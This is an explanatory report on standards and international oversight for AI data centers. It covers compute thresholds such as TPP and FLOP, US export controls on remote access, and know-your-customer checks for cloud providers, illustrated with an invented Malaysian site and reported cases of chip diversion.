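# Data center standards for AI compute and the international oversight of cloud computing

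## Data centers, AI chips and the companies that run them

An AI data center is an industrial building full of processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. The company using the processors often does not own them, and it may well be in another country. Data center standards for AI compute are meant to specify what operators should know about their customers and machines, and what they should be able to prove to an inspector. Oversight becomes international because the building, the chips and the customer can each fall under a different government.

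"Compute" means both processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Some bodies use the term more broadly. ITU (2026), the UN agency for telecommunications, includes even the electrical grid that powers a data center when it writes about AI's environmental impact. In debates about oversight, the term mostly refers to the chips.

### Inside the building

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Several chips sit in a server, servers fill racks, and fast network cables join the racks into a cluster that can work on a single job. The data center supplies the cluster with electricity, cooling, an outside network connection, locks and guards.

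*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon had announced would use more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, based on 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server. Hardware has since become much denser. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026), the rack design that Nvidia published in October 2026 allows up to 250 kilowatts per rack. That is about as much as two dozen of the older servers use.

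A hypothetical data center in Malaysia serves as an example. It has 1,000 servers with 8,000 H100s and draws about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. A Singapore company owns the chips. The customers are a drug company in Japan, a software company in Germany and a start-up in Indonesia whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is Chinese.

### Training a model and running it

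Software trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Inference comes afterwards, when the finished model takes an input and produces an output, such as the answer to a question.

Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, typically a multiplication or addition of two numbers. For a training run the total is roughly:

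chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. If the Malaysian site used all 8,000 chips on one job at 40% of their peak speed, it would perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 8 × 10²⁴ in a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take the whole site about a year.

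Producing a single answer takes very little compute compared with training a model, but there are so many answers that inference takes most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from around 2021 in which Amazon's cloud arm put inference at 90% of its workload. The split may have changed since then.

The difference between training a model and running it matters for oversight because a large training run uses thousands of closely linked chips, while one copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run that copy almost anywhere. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how models are used will not be enough, and that governments also need to look at how companies develop them. The argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

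### Seven parties behind one building

A single large technology company may own the hall, the chips and the model. At rented sites, several companies divide the work, and at the invented site they divide it about as far as possible. In colocation, shown in the second row, one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and its tenants own the machines.

| Party | At the invented site | What it can see | What it can control |
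|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | A Malaysian plantation company | The lease and the building plans | The lease, slowly |
| Colocation landlord | A Malaysian property company | The tenant's name, deliveries, visitors, power draw | Doors, electricity, cooling, cables |
| Chip owner | The Singapore company | Purchase papers, serial numbers, its contract with the operator | Sale or removal of the chips |
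| Cloud operator | The chip owner's Malaysian subsidiary | Accounts, chip-hours, traffic, hardware performance | Access to the chips, customer by customer |
| Reseller | A broker in Dubai | The names and payments of its own customers | Those customers' accounts |
| Renter | The Japanese, German and Indonesian companies | Their own code, data and models | The job the chips do |
| End user | Anyone who uses the renters' products | The answers on a screen | Almost nothing |

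If the Indonesian start-up buys through the Dubai broker, the operator may see only the broker's account, and the landlord will not see even that. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian law does not require data centers to disclose their end users.

In November 2026 the *New York Times*, citing five people familiar with the arrangement, alleged that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in a building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL owns the building. YTL said claims that its sites had helped divert chips to Chinese customers were speculative. It said that it supplies space, electricity, cooling and connectivity and does not sell computing,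 according to Lowyat.NET's *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* (2026). YTL's description of its role is compatible with the allegation, because a landlord can supply only space and power while a tenant's machines do work for Alibaba.

The newspaper's sources also said that Alibaba would first commit to becoming a customer, and the regional company would use that commitment to raise funds and buy the chips. If the sources are right, the process began with Alibaba, the party near the bottom of the table, and checking who owns the chips would not have revealed its role.

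Some of these chains were quite open. In March 2026 Aolani Cloud, a company with a Cayman Islands holding structure, was planning a Malaysian cluster of about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani was to own and operate the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (2026). Aolani stressed that customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* (2026). US law permitted the arrangement at the time, but the US government moved to restrict such remote access in November.

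Data center landlords know little about the computing their tenants do, but they can shut all of it down. After the US government put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List, which bars companies from buying AI chips without a US licence, the Singapore landlord DayOne began to end its contract to supply 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' version of the story, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), says that DayOne told its banks the exit would take up to 90 days, and that its plans for a US share sale depended on a clean break. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that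 the Malaysian government prepared to advise data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies the US had listed. Lenders, investors and a host government thus all put pressure on landlords, whose only tool is crude because cutting off a tenant also cuts off all of its customers, lawful or not.

### Why governments regulate the hardware

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other ingredients of AI.

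AI compute is detectable because a cluster that draws tens of megawatts needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. It is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users can't have the same processing power at the same moment. An algorithm is hard to restrict once it has been published. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are also quantifiable, since people can count them and look up their specifications, and very few firms supply them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

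These are good reasons to think a government can find and count the 8,000 chips in the Malaysian building, but weaker reasons to think it can find out who uses them. A satellite photograph shows the roof and the cooling plant, but it can't show that the start-up in Indonesia uses the chips. Exclusion works very well, but only if the party doing it knows whom to exclude. The concentration of supply mostly helps the few countries where the suppliers are based, which don't include Malaysia.

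Malaysia has the data centers on its territory, and Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with the hardware inside their borders are better placed to impose rules on it than states without. They counted the places where the six largest public cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023 and found 101, of which 49 were in the United States and China. Malaysia had one, with chips from 2017. Such counts go out of date fast. By November 2026 Malaysia had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, about half of it serving the Chinese market, according to industry estimates that Teoh cites. The count also missed a good part of what an overseer would care about, because it left out private clusters that companies rent to one another, such as the invented site.

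One objection to the whole approach is that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Another is that a limit that makes sense this year may not once algorithms improve. Critics of licensing schemes also fear that they would protect the largest firms from competition. Sastry and colleagues report these concerns themselves. None seems to me a sufficient reason to reject rules for very large clusters, but they are strong reasons not to extend the same rules to small users.

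### Four roles for compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed to enlist the companies in the middle of the chain. A compute provider, in their sense, is a company that makes processing power available for AI, whether to paying customers or to its own staff. They want providers to stand between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do under the rules against money laundering, and they describe four roles:

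- Securer: the provider protects models and data with guards, access controls and network defenses. The authors think current practice is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers and not against expert, well-funded ones.
- Record keeper: it keeps information about customers and their use of the machines. Providers already collect much of this for billing.
- Verifier: it actively checks who a customer is, what broad type of job is running and how much compute the job has used. The authors consider this likely feasible for large jobs. Checking finer details, such as the training data, would require a look at the customer's code or data.
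- Enforcer: it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. Closing an account is easy. Blocking one particular model is not yet possible without looking inside the customer's work.

Heim and colleagues expect providers to keep much of the information they record to themselves until a law or a warrant requires them to report it. Their case study was the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the legal parts of the paper are more out of date than the technical parts.

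A harder problem is that the scheme assumes a single provider, while several companies at the Malaysian site could fit that description. The landlord controls physical access, the operator has the usage logs, and the reseller knows the customers' names. Under a rule that "the provider shall verify", each could claim that the duty belonged to another. YTL has already argued that the new US rule applies to chip importers and sellers of computing services, not to its colocation business. The operator would also have a financial reason not to report customers, since its revenue comes from them.

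### Three aims that need different facts

People who call for oversight of data centers may want to make AI development safer, enforce export controls, or protect models and data. These goals are easy to confuse, but a rule written for one may require the wrong information for another.

A safety regulator looking at the Malaysian site would want to know whether the Japanese drug company is training a model that needs testing, how much compute the run has used and whether the company has reported it. The customer's nationality would hardly matter to that regulator, but export control depends almost entirely on nationality and where the chips are. The Indonesian start-up's Chinese parent is therefore a problem for export control even if the start-up only runs a customer-service chatbot. The Chip Security Act, which a US House committee passed in 2026, would have the Commerce Department require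 location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

Protecting models and data means controlling who can reach the weights, whether by entering the building, over the network or through staff. An inspector could check most of these controls without learning any customer's name. This aim can conflict with the others, because spies could steal any extra records kept on what customers are doing.

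### Standards, regulations, certificates and agreements

The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) defines a standard as a document that specifies requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Following a standard is voluntary until someone makes it a condition of something else. A regulation is a binding government rule, usually with penalties. Certification is written confirmation by an independent body that a site or company meets a standard, normally after an audit. An international agreement is a commitment between states that may be legally or only politically binding.

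The four can work together. For example, Malaysia could pass a regulation that requires the hypothetical site to hold a certificate under a standard, and Singapore could agree to accept that certificate. In *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development*, Newman (2026) recommends that lawmakers refer to existing standards rather than invent technical requirements for each jurisdiction. Her recommendation concerns engineering quality, which many existing standards cover.

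There may be no international standard yet for governing AI compute. A search in early December 2026 found none that sets out how a data center should identify customers, account for chips or establish what the chips are used for. The search does not rule one out, since a committee may have a draft.

The closest existing standards and principles deal with other subjects. ISO and IEC, the two big international standards bodies, have one standard for how an organization manages its AI and a draft, ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design certification schemes for AI systems. The comment period for the draft ran until 3 November 2026, according to OIML's *International Standards on AI*. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes another of their standards, which covers the competence of the auditors. Their joint committee on data centers concentrates on energy, water and carbon, judging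 by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39's *SC 39 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Canada's national principles for data centers, which 42 organizations have signed, are voluntary and deal mainly with power costs, water and local benefits, according to Mondaq's *Canada Launches Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026). The "open standards" that Nvidia and its partners announced in October are engineering designs. Heim and colleagues' four roles appeared in an international body's document, ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024), but as material for a discussion. One question for the participants was whether any real-world example of effective compute governance existed.

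## Deciding which data centers and customers the rules cover

A standard for AI compute needs a threshold, because a rule that covered every owner of an AI chip would include university laboratories and animation studios. Drafters first have to choose what to measure, which could be the site's electrical power, the number of chips, their combined performance, the compute that one customer uses, or the FLOP used in a single training run. The choice affects which companies the rule covers and who can check the number.

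Suppose the Japanese drug company rents 5,000 of the 8,000 H100s at the invented Malaysian site, the German software company rents 2,200, and the Indonesian start-up with the Chinese parent rents 800.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power of the site | Large halls, whoever owns the machines | Who the customers are, and whether the machines do AI work at all | Utility, landlord, host government |
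| Number of chips | Large purchases and large clusters | Differences between weak and powerful chips | Seller, chip owner, customs, an inspector on site |
| Combined performance of the chips | Large capacity, whatever the chip model | How long a customer keeps the chips and what it does with them | Anyone with a reliable chip list and the specifications |
| Compute used by one customer | Heavy users, including those who rent a modest cluster for years | Customers who spread their work over several providers | The cloud operator, from its billing records |
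| FLOP of one training run | Developers of large models | Inference, and capable models that were cheap to train | The developer; the operator can only estimate it |

### Power and chip counts

Power is the easiest of these to measure from outside, since the utility already meters it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers power monitoring usable today for finding large clusters. But power use alone can't show whether a cluster is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such a method would raise false alarms.

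In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised chip exporters to look harder at any data center able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that such a site may have enough chips to train AI models for companies from countries of concern. Reaching 10 megawatts doesn't by itself trigger a license requirement. The invented site, at about 10.2 megawatts before cooling, would just reach that threshold.

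Under the same guidance, it is a red flag if a data center can't confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and space for the chips it is buying, because the chips may be going somewhere else.

A chip count requires more access than a power reading, but a host government can still get one. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose both their power use and their imports of GPUs, such as the H100, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then check one number against the other. For example, a site that reports 8,000 H100s but never draws more than 4 megawatts either leaves most of them idle or doesn't have them.

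A plain count also treats a five-year-old chip and a new one as equals, and US export law has a measure that avoids this.

### Total processing performance

The measure is total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review (2026) describes the calculation in words, which come to this formula:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the 2 counts both. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip works on. An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, or roughly 989 trillion operations, so its TPP is:

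2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

Because TPP takes bit length into account, a chip doesn't score higher simply for working with shorter numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same either way.

BIS controls individual chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). An H100 has more than three times that TPP. For a group of chips, the relevant number is aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips, which is about 127 million for the Malaysian site.

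TPP measures peak arithmetic performance but not how fast the chips exchange data. Eight thousand H100s in separate offices have the same total TPP as 8,000 in one cluster, although only the cluster is much good for training a large model. As Ansari describes it, the 2023 US executive order addressed this by requiring cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second.

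### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Since November 2026 the United States has required an export license for advanced chips bound for a data center that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS did not give a hardware equivalent, but according to National Law Review, exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s, 223 of the still newer B300s, or five GB200 racks with 72 B200s each.

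Housing 758 H100s takes 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about 1 megawatt, not counting cooling. The start-up's 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP, just over the threshold.

How large a model could a customer train with that much compute? Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second at peak, whichever chips supply them. At 40% of peak the customer gets about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models, and reaching it would take

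10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

The result assumes that all 758 H100s work on one job for more than a year without a breakdown, use 16-bit numbers throughout, and hold 40% utilization. At 30% utilization, the run would take about 514 days. With 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, it would take about 193 days, because the chips do twice as many operations per second, though their TPP stays the same. A rule written in FLOP therefore has to specify how to count operations on shorter numbers.

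The same assumptions allow a comparison with other figures that the US government has used:

| Figure | Status | What it measures | In H100s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations per second | October 2023, revoked | Capacity of one cluster | About 101,000 | 3 days |
| 26,900,000 TPP | January 2025, rescinded | Chips shipped to one recipient in a year | About 1,700 | 172 days |
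| 10 megawatts | May 2025, guidance | Servers that a site can power | About 7,800 | 37 days |
| 12,000,000 TPP | November 2026, in force | Access for companies from listed countries | 758 | 386 days |

The capacity and training thresholds in the 2023 order are quite consistent with each other. A cluster at the capacity threshold could finish a run at the training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A cluster with 12 million TPP would take more than ten years to finish the same run.

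The January 2025 figure was an allowance that let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year to a single recipient without a license, under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025). The official notice *New BIS License Type C75* said such quantities were well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. The arithmetic supports this for one year's chips, which would need 4.7 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Mondaq (2025), the same package of rules used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for controlling the weights of unpublished models.

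But the allowance reset every January. A buyer who used it in full for three years would have owned about 5,100 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months. The 2026 threshold closes that gap by measuring how much access a customer has, regardless of when the chips arrived.

### Thresholds with different aims

The EU threshold identifies models whose developers have extra safety duties, which Ansari lists as assessing systemic risk, reducing it and reporting serious incidents. The US threshold has a different purpose. BIS (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology.

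At the Malaysian site, the two thresholds can apply to different customers. The Indonesian start-up counts toward the US threshold because it has a Chinese parent, while the Japanese company doesn't count even though it rents six times as much. But if the Japanese company trained a general-purpose model on its 5,000 chips, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days and would have duties under the AI Act if it put the model on the EU market.

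Each threshold would work badly for the other agency. A safety regulator that adopted 12 million TPP would have to examine every customer with 95 servers, most of whom will never train a model close to the frontier. An export-control agency that adopted 10²⁵ FLOP could not act until the start-up had trained on its 800 chips for a year, and could never act if the start-up only ran a chatbot.

A rule based on computing capacity can cover different customers from one based on accumulated use. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one week has 15.8 million TPP, above the US threshold, but can perform at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. A customer that rents 500 for three years stays under the US threshold at 7.9 million TPP but could perform almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

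A standard meant to serve both aims probably needs both triggers. Aggregate TPP could determine which sites must register and which customers an operator must check before giving them access, because the operator and customer both know the capacity when they sign the contract. Accumulated chip-hours, which operators have in their billing records, could determine when to ask a customer about its training. Under the assumptions above, 10²⁵ FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours. The FLOP of a single run is a better trigger for developers than for data centers, because a data center operator would have to know where one job ends and the next begins. But Ansari observes that the EU, the US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on figures that developers or providers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

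### How thresholds age

Thresholds based on chip counts become outdated fastest. Across three generations of Nvidia hardware, the number of chips needed to reach 12 million TPP fell from 758 to 334 to 223, so a threshold of 750 chips would have allowed more than three times the intended compute. Thresholds based on power have a milder version of this problem because newer chips do more work per watt.

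TPP and FLOP don't have that flaw, but a fixed threshold in either unit still goes out of date. As chips get better and cheaper, more ordinary customers cross it, while better algorithms let developers build more capable models below it. Raising the threshold to spare the ordinary customers also exempts more of the capable models.

According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier training runs doubles about every six months. If that trend continues, a threshold set at the level of the largest run will equal a quarter of the largest run's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. That would restore the focus on the largest models, but whether it would be safe depends on what models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP can do by the time the threshold is raised, which FLOP counts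 don't measure.

Sometimes the unit a rule uses to measure computing power is flawed. An older US export-control formula counted millions of theoretical operations per second. An interagency group concluded that the formula could not keep up with advances in computer architecture, according to a rule text on the legal database vLex. The formula put machines built from cheap, widely available processors on a par with specialized ones that mattered far more to national security.

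The modern rules have had similar trouble. BIS's first AI chip controls, issued in October 2022, used two parameters. A year later, BIS replaced one of them, the speed of the connection between chips, with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The limits also began to affect CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, according to *A Growing Yard* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. BIS apparently either hadn't meant to control CPUs or hadn't expected them to reach the limits for years.

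BIS can change its numbers quickly because it sets them by regulation. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rules, and it formally rescinded them when the new threshold took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the law firm lists the threshold among the main points for industry to raise. Such quick changes are hard on operators, who plan buildings and customer contracts years ahead and got three different American standards in under two years.

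In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold, but Ansari notes that it contains no formula for doing so automatically. An international standard for data centers would have no regulator to amend its threshold. Its drafters could put the number in an annex, name the body that revises it and fix a date for each review. They should also record why they chose the number. If it was meant to catch, for example, any customer able to train a frontier model within six months, a reviser who knows this can recalculate it instead of guessing.

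### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) collects arguments against relying on compute. One is that small models can be very capable. Developers can compress a model to run on consumer hardware, fine-tune a smaller model that someone else trained, or build on parts of existing models, so the final training run may be very small.

The EU's threshold partly addresses this problem because it applies to a model's cumulative training compute. But that helps only if the last developer in the chain knows how much compute the earlier steps used, and a data center operator will rarely know that.

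Heavy use of compute at inference is a more awkward problem for thresholds based on training. A finished model often does better if it reasons for longer or produces many attempts and picks the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference, though this factor of 100 is an illustration rather than a measurement. The EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and the British code of practice all leave inference out.

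Triggers based on capacity don't have this gap, because the same chips can train a model or answer questions. The start-up's 800 H100s come to 12.7 million TPP either way. This is a good reason for a data center standard to use aggregate TPP, even in a country whose AI law counts training FLOP. Like any rule for data centers, such a standard won't cover models that people run on their own machines.

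Customers can also split their work among sites. The US rule adds up "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that can operate as a single pool through physical or digital network connections. That should stop one operator from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. The rule's effect is less clear when a customer rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated companies. Each company sees 7.9 million TPP and has no reason to know about the other. Ansari's hardware paper points out that each provider's billing records cover only its own business. Somebody would have to add up the totals for each customer's ultimate parent company, most obviously a government that receives reports from both providers.

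How serious a problem splitting is depends on how well training works across distant sites. When BIS explained its January 2025 rules in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it wrote that the most advanced models needed large clusters and that leading developers planned to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. If that holds, splitting is mainly an option for developers who can accept being some way behind the frontier, but those may be the developers who matter for export control.

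Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Defenders of thresholds mostly concede much of this. They reply, and Ansari agrees, that a threshold works as a first screen, after which someone tests the model itself and watches how people use it. Unlike a capability test, a compute threshold can be applied before training starts, when there is no model to test, because the operator already knows how many chips the customer has reserved.

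However, the reply depends on how well the screen works. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP turn out to be able to do serious harm, a screen at 10²⁵ will miss them, and lowering it would cover a large number of harmless developers. This is a serious problem for safety rules but matters less for export controls, which ration the compute itself. Even so, better algorithms will let a company just under the export limit do more each year with the same 757 chips.

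## Identifying who rents the compute

A threshold for each customer works only if the operator knows who the customer is. Banks have long run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who their clients are and who owns or controls them. Two detailed proposals would extend the practice to compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes thorough checks on the few customers able to train a frontier model. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), a proposed rule, would require US cloud companies to run lighter checks on all their foreign customers, including people on free trials.

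### The check, step by step

Under the US proposal, the operator would first identify the customer by collecting a name, an address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in. Egan and Heim would add proof of incorporation, a tax number, the articles of association and the names of directors and senior managers. A large company has these papers ready because its bank has already asked for them, but requiring them from someone who rents one virtual server for an afternoon would be disproportionate. The operator also has to decide whether customers can start before it has verified their papers. Making them wait annoys honest customers, but letting them start immediately means a dishonest one could finish a short job before the checks are done.

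The operator next needs to ask which people and which companies own the customer. Both proposals define a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. The ultimate parent, which matters for export control, is a company. If a listed Chinese group owns all of a customer but no shareholder has 25% of the group, an operator that looks only for people with large stakes may never learn where the group is headquartered. A standard should also specify how to count indirect stakes. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that holds 40% of the customer has 24% by multiplication, just under the threshold, but controls the whole 40%. Tracing owners through several countries' company registers is slow, and some registers don't list owners.

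The customer then states what it wants the chips for and how many it needs. Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level overview, plus details of anyone the customer will sublet to. A more precise statement is easier to check later but may reveal trade secrets, while one as vague as "AI research" is useless to the operator. The operator can at least compare the purpose with the size of the order. If a company with a few hundred users wants 5,000 linked chips for its chatbot, the operator should ask why. Egan and Heim concede that providers will struggle to verify the stated purpose, partly because some sell services designed to prevent them from seeing customers' data.

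Screening customers against government lists is cheap because software can do most of it. The obvious lists are the US Entity List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. But a name search can miss a listed company's new subsidiary. Egan and Heim therefore suggest also screening for a broader "high-risk" profile, which could include directors with ties to a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, and funding from an unclear source. The profile would catch more risky customers but also raise more false alarms. For example, a German company might match because one of its directors also works at a Chinese research institute. Under their scheme, a match leads to a report to the government but not automatically to a refusal, so an innocent company would be on file but could continue renting chips.

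The US proposal would require providers to keep records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. The records would cover what the customer submitted, how the provider verified it and how the provider resolved any discrepancies. Investigators would like the records kept longer because they may hear about a case late, but each extra year would leave more home addresses and identity documents for a thief to steal.

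Ownership can change after the contract is signed, so the operator has to repeat its checks. An annual check is easy to audit, but if a Chinese group buys the customer in February, the operator may not find out until the following January. Checks triggered by events, such as a larger order or an unexpected pattern of use, can reveal a change sooner but depend on someone noticing the event. Using both seems sensible, as does a contract term requiring the customer to report a new parent company within days.

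The last choice is what operators report to an authority. If they report only suspicious customers, the authority's files stay small and most businesses keep their privacy. But catching customers who split their orders among providers requires reports on every customer above some size.

### Egan and Heim's warnings

Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. That would have covered only a handful of models. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert each customer's bill into FLOP without looking at its code or data. The scheme includes warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer that reaches it without having passed the check loses access.

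With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Japanese drug company using 5,000 chips at the hypothetical Malaysian site would trigger the warnings after 29 and 47 days and reach the threshold after 58. The operator would have 11 days between the second warning and the cutoff, which isn't long to identify the company's owners if they are hidden behind companies in three countries.

Egan and Heim expect that customers will rarely reach the threshold before the provider has checked them. They think most customers will use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, and large orders usually go through a sales team, so the provider can run the check before signing a contract. The warnings are a fallback for customers whose needs grow.

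A customer's total compute use is also only a rough guide to the size of the model it trains. Egan and Heim note that development may take two to four times the compute of the final training run, since developers experiment first. A customer could therefore cross the threshold even if its final training run used only a quarter of that amount. This error is tolerable if crossing the threshold triggers an identity check, but less so if it triggers a safety investigation.

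The scheme suits export control less well, because the Indonesian start-up with 800 H100s would take six months to trigger even the first warning. Egan and Heim had China in mind, but they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and wanted to bar only companies on the Entity List from renting compute above the threshold. They argued that a provider can shut off a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall an exported one.

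### The US proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal, by contrast, arose mainly from concern about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. It therefore sets no minimum size for identity checks, and it covers services such as content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI.

Each provider would write its own identification program, collect basic data from all customers and verify the identities of the foreign ones. Once a year it would certify its program to the department and disclose how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Foreign resellers would need their own programs, and a provider with evidence that a reseller had no working program would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would also report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.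 The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The range is so wide because the upper figure includes every US telecommunications reseller.

The rule still seems to be formally pending. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later event and gives the proposal's status as "processing consultation". A search in early December 2026 found neither a final rule nor a withdrawal.

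Part of the proposed rule's legal basis no longer exists, however. The identity checks rest on an executive order from January 2021, while the AI training reports and the duties for foreign resellers rest on the October 2023 order. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register mentions both orders but describes only the 2023 order as revoked. The department could probably still finalize the basic identity check, but it would need another legal basis for the parts most relevant to AI.

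### A Thai company with a Chinese parent

Suppose the Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a company in Thailand. A Cayman Islands holding company owns the Thai company, and a group in Shenzhen owns the holding company.

| Party | What it learns | What it may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian landlord | The operator's name and its power draw | That the reseller exists |
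| Malaysian operator | The reseller's papers, owners and payments; chip-hours; login addresses | The Thai company's name |
| Singapore reseller | The Thai company's papers, payments and stated purpose; its Cayman shareholder | The Shenzhen parent |
| Thai company | Its own chain of ownership | Which building the chips are in |

The operator could follow every step of the check and still miss the Thai company, because the operator's customer is the reseller, a genuine Singapore business with genuine owners. Logins from Thailand would be a clue, unless the Thai engineers connect through the reseller's network. The reseller knows the Thai company but may not ask who owns its Cayman shareholder. It has little reason to, since it could lose a customer because of the answer.

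The 2024 proposal wouldn't have covered this case, in which none of the parties is American and the servers are in Malaysia. It applies to US providers and foreign resellers of US cloud services, and excludes US providers' foreign subsidiaries.

The US rule of November 2026 reaches further because it is tied to the chips. The Thai company's 1,000 H100s amount to 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million, and the rule takes into account the direct customer's ultimate parent, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that chip sellers must now also ask data centers about their customers. But the operator can't pass on a name it doesn't have, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas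 Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle it to the information.

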